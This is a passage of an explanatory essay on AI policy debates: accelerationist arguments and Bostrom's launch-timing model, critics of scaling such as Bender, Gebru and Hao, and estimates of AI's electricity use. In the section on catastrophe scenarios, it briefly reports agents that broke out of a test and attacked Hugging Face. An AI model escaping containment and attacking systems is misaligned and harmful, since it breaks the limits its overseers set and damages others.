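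David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's leading adviser on AI, wants much the same policy but doesn't use physics to argue for it. In September 2026 he said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports that Sacks suspected a plan behind the panic. After researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off new calls for regulation, Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated".

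Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use, went further that month. He sees a "0% chance" of an AI doomsday and considers AI leaders who warn of one irresponsible (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). He wants America to move "as fast as we can", though without releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*), and he prefers existing laws to new ones for AI (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). Only weeks earlier, he had advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*).

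Huang profits from selling the chips that a faster race requires, and Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies. Molly White, a critic of the industry, argues in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that e/acc puts a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's old impulses. That may explain why investors liked it, but accelerationists can have money at stake and still be right. They make five main arguments.

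### "Delay costs lives"

Andreessen writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing a life-saving AI from existing is "a form of murder". One can calculate when delay would cause more deaths than it prevents.

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. Suppose that AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, that a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that only people alive today count, all equally. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives. If the extra year of safety work lowers the chance of extinction by x, it saves x times 8 billion lives on average. The two balance when

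x = 60 million / 8 billion = 0.0075

or 0.75 percentage points. If a year of work cut the risk from 10 percent to 9, waiting would save 80 million people on average and lose 60 million. If it cut the risk only to 9.5 percent, waiting would save 40 million and lose 60 million. Anyone who puts the whole risk below 0.75 percent should never wait, because there is not enough risk to remove.

The assumptions are generous to speed, and relaxing them lowers the bar.

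| Assumption changed | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents only half of deaths | 0.38 points |
| AI cures diseases but not ageing, so each person it saves gains 10 years, while a catastrophe costs each person 40 | 0.19 points |
| 8 billion future people also count | 0.38 points |
| 80 billion future people also count | 0.07 points |

The most careful version of the argument comes from Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to start the worry about superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligent medicine, they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400. If the only choice is to build it now or never, building it lengthens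 the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97 percent.

People can also wait while safety improves. Bostrom derives the wait that gives those alive today the most expected years:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch immediately.

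The result depends heavily on the annual death rate, m₀, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, to match the 40 remaining years. But 2.5 percent of 8 billion people is 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number, which is 62 million by his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Because the world's population is fairly young, 2.5 percent is reasonable as an average over people's remaining lives but much too high for the next few years. The table shows the best wait at each death rate if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year.

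| Risk if launched today | Best wait, death rate 2.5% | Best wait, death rate 0.75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 10% | none | about 5 years |
| 20% | about 8 months | about 11 years |
| 50% | about 9 years | about 20 years |

The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the right answer lies between the two columns. For someone who accepts Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, that could mean waiting several years, even if they give no weight to future generations.

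Bostrom also tries more complicated models. He expects safety research to go fastest once AGI exists and people can study the real system. He therefore suggests developing it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whose importance Bostrom spent much of his career defending. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he thinks a solid majority of the world should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom anticipates part of this criticism. In his online post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that other important factors could change the answer, and he endorses no policy in the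 paper itself.

An earlier analysis, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), concluded that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a higher risk. This is a reason to be careful about who makes the decision, since an elderly billionaire has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy child does.

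If AI can save lives, Andreessen is right that delaying it leads to deaths. But his conclusion that any delay is wrong follows only if the risk from AI is also tiny, or if waiting would do almost nothing to reduce it.

### "The catastrophe scenarios are unfounded"

Huang argues that predictions of extinction have no basis in science. Nobody has seen an AI take over anything, and the doomers' argument depends on predictions about systems that do not yet exist. Andreessen adds that excessive caution also does harm. He blames the precautionary principle, the rule that people should prove a technology safe before using it, for stopping the spread of nuclear power, and he considers this perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime.

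Doomers answer that new technologies normally lack precedents, and that this doesn't prove they are safe. They can also point to existing behaviour, such as the agents that broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Huang's prediction of zero risk is itself very confident, and it only concerns the world ending by 2030, so someone could agree with it and still expect a catastrophe in 2035.

Accelerationists can fairly reply that these incidents fall far short of extinction, and that a society that demanded proof against every imaginable disaster would never build anything. These points support a low estimate of the risk, but the argument against delay works only if the estimate is below about 1 percent, and neither Huang nor Andreessen has shown how to justify an estimate that low.

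Doomers and accelerationists disagree partly about which outcomes would be good, not just how likely they are. If machines replaced humanity and settled the galaxy, most doomers would call it an existential catastrophe, while Jezos and bayeslord might consider it a success if the machines were conscious.

### "Regulation protects large firms"

Complying with a rule often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. A $5 million safety audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a firm with $50 million a year, but only a hundredth of a percent for a firm with $50 billion. Large companies may therefore welcome rules that hurt their rivals more, and may help write them. Economists call this regulatory capture, and Andreessen includes it in his list of enemies. Sacks suspects the leading AI companies of something similar.

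One answer is to write laws that apply only above a certain size. Accelerationists distrust this because a legislature can lower the threshold later. A more basic objection to the accelerationists' argument is that scaling already favours the largest firms. Few start-ups can match Anthropic's spending on compute, so leaving the market alone would not keep the most advanced AI open to small companies. The argument is more convincing against rules that reach small developers and people who share models freely.

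Sacks also asks the AI companies why they need the government's permission to slow down, as Bolt (2026) reports in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. The companies usually answer that one that stops alone will fall behind. Bostrom thinks the leading company could safely give up some of its lead to take extra precautions, but he estimates that lead at a few months at most. Anthropic has slowed some of its own work, so Sacks is right that voluntary restraint is possible, but it is unclear how long it can last.

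### "A rival will build it anyway"

Andreessen warns that democracies with weak technology lose to their autocratic rivals. In AI, he and others usually mean China. If China will build superintelligence whatever America does, American restraint affects only who gets it first.

How much danger this justifies depends on how bad losing would be. Suppose a government values winning safely at 1, living under the rival's AI at 0.5 and catastrophe at 0. If it stays out, the rival builds the AI with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, so staying out is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. If it joins the race, it has an even chance of winning, so surviving is worth 0.75 on average. Joining is worthwhile as long as the total risk of catastrophe stays below 40 percent, because 0.6 × 0.75 is also 0.45. But if living under the rival's AI is worth 0.9, the limit falls to about 15 percent.

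Both results assume that the rival will not stop. Officials in Beijing can make the same assumption about Washington, and then each side races because it expects the other to. An agreement could leave both better off. Bostrom suggests that two countries at about the same stage might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle. He adds that this could fail if a country cheated in secret or the work moved to states that never signed. These are serious reasons to doubt that a particular agreement would hold, but they don't show that racing is safe, and an AI that nobody can control would be no better for the country that built it first than for its rival.

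### "Nobody can stop progress"

The boldest argument for speed is that nobody can stop technocapitalism and there is no going back. According to Studio Dirt, a newsletter that quotes e/acc's manifesto, the movement's founders held this view. On this view, a campaign to pause AI is futile and the other arguments for speed are almost unnecessary.

If that were true, a campaign to accelerate AI would be just as unnecessary. Andreessen's favourite example is also evidence against it. He regrets that America never built the 1,000 nuclear power plants that Richard Nixon called for by 2000. Rightly or wrongly, governments and voters held back a powerful and profitable technology for half a century.

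A more modest version of the argument that AI is inevitable survives this objection. Software is easy to copy, unlike reactors, which are large and easy to find, and chips and algorithms would probably keep improving during a pause. Bostrom worries that when the pause ended, developers could use all those improvements at once, and progress would be more sudden and dangerous than if it had never stopped. It may well be impossible to prevent AI permanently. But most proposals to slow AI are about when it arrives and in what condition, and a delay of a few years could matter a great deal even if the technology is inevitable.

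### Who counts as an accelerationist?

The definition used so far has two parts: wanting AI developed as fast as possible and wanting little regulation. People who want one often want the other, but not always.

| Person | Preferred pace | Rules for AI | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon | As fast as possible | Opposes them | Not worried, and accepts machine successors |
| Andreessen | As fast as possible | Opposes them | Dismisses it |
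| Huang | As fast as possible, without unsafe releases | Prefers existing laws | Zero by 2030 |
| Sacks | Up to the companies | Leaves safety to developers | Calls the fear a panic |
| Bostrom | Fast, then a short pause | Fears that a bad pause could backfire | Takes it seriously |
| Buterin | Defensive technology first | Would accept some | About 10 percent |
| Amodei | Slower than now | Wants more oversight | Takes it seriously |

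Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is the hardest to place. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he proposed d/acc, in which the d stands mainly for "defensive". He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good, but he wants people to develop technologies that protect them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, faster than those that help attackers. In January 2025 he suggested that governments might also prepare a way to cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two in an emergency, which is much closer to what many doomers ask for than to e/acc. One problem with his plan is that defence is often hard to tell from attack, since an AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first.

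Haggstrom calls Amodei an accelerationist because Amodei describes terrible risks in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and still insists on pushing ahead. The label fits Anthropic's work better than Amodei's stated position, since by September 2026 he and Altman were both calling for slower development at the frontier, a call Huang rejected. If building powerful AI were enough to make someone an accelerationist, the label would apply to nearly every leading laboratory, including those whose leaders signed the statement on extinction.

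Sacks opposes government control of AI, but when companies say they want to slow down, he replies that they are free to. Many libertarians would agree with him without caring how quickly AI improves, just as someone can oppose a legal limit on alcohol without wanting people to drink more.

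## Critics of scaling: what they object to and how they differ from other sceptics

Critics of scaling object to the harm caused by the pursuit of ever larger models, and they would object even if AI could never threaten humanity's survival. Unlike doomers and accelerationists, they have no catchy name. They include computer scientists, linguists, journalists and labour organisers.

Their complaint began mildly with *Green AI* (2019), which used the term "Red AI" for research that gets better results mainly by using more resources. The paper accepted that extra resources still improved results, though by less and less, and asked researchers to give more credit for efficiency.

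### From *Stochastic Parrots* to *Empire of AI*

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is the most influential statement of the position. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team while working on the paper. The paper is about how big is too big for a language model. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, and its Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.6 trillion, more than 4,000 times as many.

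Bender and colleagues argue that the problems get worse as language models get larger. Larger models use more energy. They also need so much training text that nobody can document what is in it. Text from the internet over-represents young people and rich countries, and it contains a lot of racism and sexism, which the models learn. Because the models write fluently, readers assume there is meaning behind the text. Bender and colleagues say that a language model only stitches together sequences of words according to how they combined in its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They call such a model a "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means governed by probability).

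Misplaced trust in fluent text can hurt people. In one case from the paper, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew.

The paper's recommendations are modest. Researchers should weigh the environmental and financial costs before they start a project, and collect only as much data as they can document. They should hold "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. The field should also explore approaches other than building larger models.

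The paper became famous partly because of a dispute at Google. Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots* says that Google fired Gebru nine days before the conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. Google said she had resigned, because she had set conditions for staying that it would not meet. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, added that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient. A few months later Google also fired Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru and is listed on the published paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", of "The Aether". Google said Mitchell had broken its rules on confidential files.

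Both sides agree that Google wanted its employees' names off the paper. The critics saw this as evidence of a problem the paper had barely discussed: companies building large models also employ many of the people best placed to study the harm. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do such research independently.

By 2025 the critics were writing more about companies than about models. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's report for that year, Brennan, Kak and West (2025) argue that the important question about OpenAI is whether its unaccountable power is good for society, not whether ChatGPT is useful. They expect the industry's present course to harm the public "whether or not the technology even works well". They want workers to organise and a "zero trust" policy under which AI companies no longer assess themselves.

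In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna of DAIR argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for many unrelated kinds of automation, and that inflated claims help managers replace workers with something worse. They advise people to ask exactly what a product automates and who benefits, and to ridicule the silliest claims.

The journalist Karen Hao brought the critique to a wider audience with *Empire of AI*, a 2025 bestseller that won a National Book Critics Circle Award. Hao spoke to about 260 people, including some 90 current and former OpenAI staff. She argues that AI companies resemble colonial empires because they take data and creative work that isn't theirs, underpay the people who prepare it, influence what researchers study, and justify all this with a mission to save or civilise humanity. The comparison has limits, since empires conquered people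 by force and most of OpenAI's customers sign up willingly. But the book's main claim, that a few executives chose to make AI so big, could be true even if the comparison fails.

In January 2026 Hao told The Intercept that "AI" is a word like "transportation", which covers everything from bicycles to rockets. She said companies advertise the benefits of the bicycle while they build the rocket.

### The argument

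These works differ in tone and emphasis, but together they make one argument:

1. Pursuing scale is a choice, not a necessity.
2. Its costs are large, and they fall heavily on people who gain little.
3. Its gains, and control over the technology, go to a few companies.
4. Smaller systems built for particular tasks could supply much of the benefit.

The critics conclude that companies, researchers and governments should stop treating scale as the main route to progress and put their effort into smaller systems. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. Gaël Varoquaux works at the French research institute Inria, Sasha Luccioni works at the AI company Hugging Face, and Meredith Whittaker is the president of the messaging service Signal.

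The claims about costs and control are reasons to think that scaling does harm, and the other two are reasons to think that people could avoid this harm without giving up too much. If smaller systems could do very little, the critics would have to show that the harm outweighs everything large models can do, which is much harder.

### Is scale a choice?

Hao blames OpenAI for starting the race. She told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that DeepMind had pursued AGI earlier without treating it as a race or assuming it needed enormous resources. OpenAI presented itself as the good alternative to Google, then decided that staying ahead required far more data and computing power, and other companies followed. Brennan and colleagues suggest a motive for the larger firms, which already own the data centres and so have the advantage if bigger models are better.

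But companies may have chosen scale because it worked. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods using a lot of computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Varoquaux and colleagues reply that he was partly wrong, since companies are also using more computation by spending more on it. Epoch AI's estimates support them. By its figures, compute grows fivefold a year and its total cost 3.5-fold, so cheaper computation explains a factor of only about 1.4. The correction is fair and shows that scaling is expensive, but it doesn't show that another method would have worked as well.

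A company might also say that it has no real choice, because any firm that stops scaling will lose to one that carries on. Hao answers that talk of inevitability is itself political. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, she thinks it closes off debate and protects a few corporations from accountability. She told The Intercept that protests had already blocked data centres worth more than $60 billion. Governments and voters can change which projects go ahead, so society can choose whether to scale, even if a single company has much less freedom than Hao's account suggests.

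### Who pays and who gains?

Bender and colleagues object less to the total harm from large models than to who suffers it. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to bear the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody is building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi. Hao makes a similar argument about workers, such as the Kenyans who sorted violent and sexual text for OpenAI for about $2 an hour.

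One response is that the critics exaggerate how much electricity and water AI uses. Varoquaux and colleagues themselves estimated that all the world's data centres account for little more than 1 percent of electricity demand, and they found it hard to determine AI's share of that. Hao has also had to correct a comparison of water use in her book that was a thousand times too high.

The critics reply that the totals are rising and that better efficiency may not stop the rise. Varoquaux and colleagues cite the Jevons paradox, in which a more efficient technology becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that total consumption rises. If the energy for each chatbot answer halved but people asked for three times as many answers, energy use would rise by 50 percent. But energy use doesn't always rise. If people asked for only one and a half times as many, it would fall by 25 percent.

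Another response is that large models now help many more people than they did in 2021. Chatbots work in dozens of languages and are often free. It is therefore hard to argue that the people harmed by these models generally gain little from them, though this is still true of some. Hao describes a Memphis neighbourhood where residents breathe exhaust from the gas turbines that power one of Elon Musk's data centres. A free chatbot does little to make up for dirty air, and residents who never use one gain nothing.

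### Who controls the technology?

There is strong evidence that a few companies control large-scale AI. Varoquaux and colleagues report that three cloud companies, which rent out computing power, supplied two-thirds of the $27 billion that young AI companies raised in 2023. Start-ups then pay cloud providers up to 80 or 90 percent of what they raise in early funding rounds, returning much of the money to the cloud industry. The start-up Jasper sold writing help based on OpenAI's models before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which offered much the same service.

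Accelerationists would answer that users gain far more than the companies do, and point to Andreessen's estimate that creators get 2 percent of the gains. Competition may also be healthier than the critics suggest. Brennan and colleagues say that the list of key players, Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, has hardly changed, but the last three did not exist before 2015.

The critics can reply that cheap access gives users no say over how companies develop the technology or whom they sell it to. In 2024 OpenAI softened its ban on military uses and later partnered with the weapons company Anduril. Varoquaux and colleagues point out that the public had no say in this. Newcomers also depend on large, older companies for computing power and customers, as OpenAI did on Microsoft.

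The claim about control is more convincing than the claim about gains. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, and a company that sells its product at a loss is passing some of the benefit to its customers. Chip-makers and cloud companies profited much more reliably, because the model builders had to pay them whether or not the models made money.

### Could smaller systems do the job?

Varoquaux and colleagues collected examples of small or simple systems that do as well as much larger ones or are useful on their own. Several use logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted pieces of information about a case and converts the total into a probability.

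| Task | Smaller system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting seizures after epilepsy surgery | Logistic regression | As accurate as deep learning |
| Making predictions from hospital records | Logistic regression | As accurate as deep learning in one well-known study |
| Making predictions from business data in tables | Models built from decision trees | More accurate and much faster than neural networks |
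| Household jobs such as serving dishes | Robot using an 11-million-parameter vision model, with training by a person | Completed many of the jobs by itself |

They also found that performance on several standard tests levels off as models grow, and that a general-purpose model uses more energy per query than one built for the task. Gebru told Satyanarayana (2026), in *Timnit Gebru*, that she admires Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that builds language-revival tools on a small budget.

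However, most of these systems do one well-defined job with suitable data. Large language models are popular largely because people can give them jobs that nobody planned for, such as explaining a legal letter or repairing a spreadsheet. A thousand specialised systems might cover many of those jobs, but somebody would have to build and maintain them all. Small models can also depend on large ones. Bender and colleagues note that compact versions of BERT, made by training a small model to imitate the full one, still rely on large amounts of data and processing.

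Hao's preferred counterexample is DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the "Quasi-Religious" Push*, she says it matched American models for about $6 million in training costs, when OpenAI was spending hundreds of millions or more. The $6 million covered only the final training run, not the research before it. DeepSeek is good evidence that American companies were using more computing power than they needed, but it is not a small model. It had 671 billion parameters, so Varoquaux and colleagues call it "very large".

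Varoquaux and colleagues reply that they never denied that scale is sometimes useful, but object that researchers have neglected everything else. Reviewers ask for experiments that university laboratories can't afford, and popular tests reward size but ignore cost. Varoquaux and colleagues want every study of a large model to include a comparison with a simpler one, and every paper to report its energy use. These proposals are sensible even for someone who loves large models, because they would show where the extra size is worth paying for.

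Smaller systems can provide much of the benefit in medicine, business forecasting and other areas where the task is clearly defined. There is far less evidence that they can do so in open-ended work such as programming. Hao goes well beyond the evidence when she promises "the benefits of AI without any of the costs".

### How critics of scaling differ from other sceptics

Critics of scaling would object to an enormous model that depended on underpaid workers, strained a town's water supply and gave the company that built it great power, even if the model were reliable and profitable. Many of the other sceptics who are often grouped with them would have to give up their main complaint in that case, because they object chiefly that the models are unreliable or unprofitable.

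The psychologist Gary Marcus doubts that more scaling will produce general intelligence. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that neural networks, the technology behind today's models, remain unreliable however large they grow, and that researchers should combine them with systems that follow explicit rules. Marcus objects to scaling mainly as a method. A model that reached general intelligence through scaling alone would prove him wrong, but he would welcome a hybrid system that achieved it. He also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, joining the doomers in that campaign despite his doubts about scaling.

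Many critics of scaling are scaling sceptics too. Bender and colleagues deny that language models understand language, and Hao often cites a survey in which about three-quarters of AI researchers doubted that the field was on the path to AGI. But this scepticism is separate from the arguments about costs and control, and it is risky to rely on. Models have improved enormously since Marcus wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, as the rise in AGI scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5 illustrates. If critics attack large models mainly for being useless, each improvement weakens their case. More capable models do not weaken the argument about costs in this way, and they strengthen the one about control.

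Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world, but over decades, because companies and institutions adopt new technology much more slowly than engineers invent it. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them.

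Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can keep control of AI, so they reject the doomers' fears and proposed restrictions. They would rather make society resilient enough to absorb accidents and misuse. This doesn't require smaller models, so they could accept the imaginary giant model as long as people adopted it gradually and stayed in charge. They could treat its effects on workers and the town as problems for ordinary regulation. The two groups still get along well enough that Narayanan contributed to or commented on *Artificial Power*.

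Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, thinks the industry is a financial disaster. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, August 2026), he concedes that language models are interesting and can speed up small tasks. One helped him fix his son's Minecraft add-on after half an hour of trying. But he thinks the cost, which he puts at more than a trillion dollars, is inexcusable for such mediocre results. Fixing a Minecraft add-on is poor evidence of what the best models can do for a professional programmer, so his financial argument is stronger than his technical one.

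A profitable giant model would answer Zitron's financial complaint, but it might worry the AI Now Institute even more, since profits would make its developer harder to challenge. Brennan and colleagues share Zitron's view that AI is a bubble. That view seems slightly at odds with their warnings about the industry's power, and they admit that the situation is "at times contradictory". Both claims can be true, because a company can influence governments and reshape towns for years before investors lose patience. Hao fears that ordinary people would suffer most from a crash.

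Some people reject AI altogether, and the size of models is secondary for them. *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence* (2025) comes close to this position. It argues that people use large language models mostly for misinformation, surveillance and creating desires, and finds it "hard to see why such systems should exist at all". But it accepts that they have some benefits and leaves the decision to the public, preferably without the AI industry's involvement.

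A consistent refuser would also reject many small systems. Hao's early reporting covered facial recognition companies in South Africa whose products helped people patrol and restrict the movement of Black residents. Such a system could run on modest hardware and solar power and still be oppressive. This is a gap in the argument against scaling, because if the worst harm comes from what a system is for, making it smaller may only make it cheaper to use.

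### Reform or refusal?

The critics disagree about how much AI to keep. Varoquaux and colleagues are among the reformers, and want researchers to change their habits. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) builds on their paper and concludes that people should neither always default to scaling nor always argue against it.

Hao hopes that protests, lawsuits and other pressure will shrink AI companies from empires into ordinary businesses that sell useful products without exploiting anyone. She told Mahale, in *Karen Hao on how the imperial myth of AI's inevitability*, that AI can escape colonial patterns only if it is local. Gebru wants research funding that doesn't come from corporations or the military. She also distrusts reforms that AI companies propose. According to Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she thinks their leaders want to police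 themselves to avoid liability under existing laws.

*Artificial Power* contains arguments for both reforming AI and refusing it. It says in one heading that it is time to build, "just not AI", yet the same chapter imagines AI that supports good jobs and protects people from danger at work. It seems to hold that AI could in principle serve the public but will not under the companies that now control it. A reformer could accept that and ask for new owners or stricter laws, while someone inclined to refuse AI could take it as a reason to keep AI out of schools and hospitals until that control changes, which may take a very long time.

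The AI Resist List, a public database that Hao and others launched in May 2026, records opposition to the industry in many forms, from lawsuits and strikes to local campaigns and works of art. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute traces the list's approach to a framework called "Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining", whose last two words imply that something is worth keeping. The list itself describes large generative systems as only one of many versions of AI.

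This breadth helps the critics campaign together, because a reformer and a refuser can oppose the same data centre. They would disagree about a hospital that wanted a small, efficient model to read scans. Varoquaux and colleagues would ask whether the model beat a simpler method and how much energy it used. A refuser would ask whether the hospital was buying it to employ fewer radiologists, and might oppose the purchase even if the model passed every test.

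## What scaling costs people and the environment

Critics of scaling say that its costs are large and fall heavily on people who gain little. Electricity is one of the easier costs to measure, but people still argue about it with very different figures, because some count the energy used per answer and others count the total used by data centres. A chatbot's answer takes less energy than nine seconds of television, yet data centres will soon use as much electricity as Japan.

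### How much electricity AI uses

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*. One TWh would supply nearly 100,000 American homes for a year. The IEA's April 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts the total at 485 TWh for 2025 and projects about 950 TWh for 2030.

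These totals include streaming, online banking and everything else that data centres do. Centres that mainly run AI used 155 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA figure Hannah Ritchie cites in *How much electricity does AI consume?*. Their consumption had grown by 50 percent in a year, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. The other two figures in the last column follow from those growth rates.

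| Year | All data centres | AI-focused data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 415 TWh | about 100 TWh |
| 2025 | 485 TWh | 155 TWh |
| 2030 (forecast) | 950 TWh | about 465 TWh |

AI-focused centres therefore caused about three-quarters of the growth in 2025, and should cause about two-thirds of it up to 2030.

All data centres used a still modest 1.5 percent or so of the world's electricity in 2025. The IEA expects about 3 percent in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today. Ritchie estimates AI's share at 0.5 percent of electricity and less than 0.2 percent of all energy. The second figure is lower because cars, boilers and factories burn so much fuel directly.

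The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reports the IEA's estimate that data centres emit 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 0.4 percent of the 41.6 billion tonnes emitted worldwide. The agency expects data centres' emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2 percent of the world's electricity sector emissions. Hao exaggerated when she told the climate news site Drilled that the industry is "burning down the earth", but AI is adding to emissions that need to fall. In the United States, data centres could account for half of all growth in electricity demand over the next five years.

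### Why one answer uses so little

The best measurement of the energy and water used by a single AI answer comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the power Google's machines drew while serving its Gemini chatbot, including power for cooling and for spare machines kept idle for surges in demand. The median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of energy and 0.26 millilitres of cooling water, or about five drops. A narrower method that counted little more than the active chips would have given 0.10 Wh.

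Google has an interest in a low number, and the study leaves out training, users' devices and the internet connection between those devices and Google. But other estimates are close. Epoch AI calculated about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT prompt, and Sam Altman has given 0.34 Wh, though he didn't explain how OpenAI worked it out.

ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion prompts a day. If each used 0.24 Wh, a year of them would take

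2.5 billion × 0.24 Wh × 365 ≈ 219 billion Wh ≈ 0.22 TWh

That is about 0.14 percent of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The IEA says that even if a simple AI query replaced every internet search in the world, the total would stay below 4 TWh a year.

Part of the gap comes from using a median, which is the energy used by the prompt in the middle. Total energy use depends on the average, which a few very long jobs can raise. If nine requests use 0.24 Wh each and a tenth starts a long job that uses 150 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh, but the average is about 15 Wh, more than sixty times as much.

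Training accounts for some of the rest. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly used 0.31 TWh to train Grok 4, more than the sum above gives for a year of ChatGPT answers. Still, it would take 500 such training runs to use 155 TWh. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) cites industry estimates from 2019 that 80 to 90 percent of machine-learning computation goes into running already-trained models.

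Ritchie thinks the largest share of the energy may go to AI that people barely notice, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising, translation and office software. Video generation also takes far more energy than text. Nobody outside the companies can check how the energy is divided, because the companies don't publish a breakdown. The IEA calculated its total from server shipments and the power servers draw, so the total is more reliable than any estimate of what the servers were used for.

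AI agents may use far more energy per prompt than chatbots. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published in The Climate Brink, climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimated his own energy use over eight weeks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. His 1,138 prompts used about 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), or 150 Wh each, roughly 600 times Google's figure for a chat prompt. Each prompt set off about 12 separate calls to the model, and the agent reread its previous work at every step. The estimate is highly uncertain, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh per prompt, because Anthropic publishes no energy figures. Hausfather also acknowledges that he uses AI more than most people.

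At that rate he would use about 1.1 megawatt-hours a year, a tenth of an average American household's electricity. If 100 million people worked the same way, they would need 110 terawatt-hours, over two-thirds of what all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. So the reassuring numbers about chatbots are correct, but, as the newsletter *The IEA Weighs in* points out, they are an increasingly poor guide to AI's total demand.

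| Question | Figure to use |
|---|---|
| Does asking a chatbot a question waste much energy? | 0.24 to 0.34 Wh per text prompt |
| What does a day of heavy work with agents use? | About 3 kWh, more than two refrigerators |
| How much electricity does AI use worldwide? | About 155 TWh in 2025 |
| How much will all data centres need? | About 950 TWh in 2030 |
| What will a new data centre do to a town? | None of these, because it depends on the site |

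### The five cars

Critics have sometimes used figures that were far too high. In 2019 the computer scientist Emma Strubell and her colleagues estimated the emissions from an automated search, in which a program tries many designs for a language model to find a better one. *Counting Carbon* (2023) gives their result as 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars emit in their lifetimes. Bender and colleagues repeated the 284-tonne figure in *Stochastic Parrots*.

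Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, had access to the details of the search and found that it had emitted 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less than Strubell's team had estimated. Strubell's team had assumed standard graphics chips and a data centre of average efficiency, while Google had used its own chips and a more efficient data centre. Google used the design found by the search to build a chatbot called Meena, which saved 48 tonnes, or 15 times what the search had emitted.

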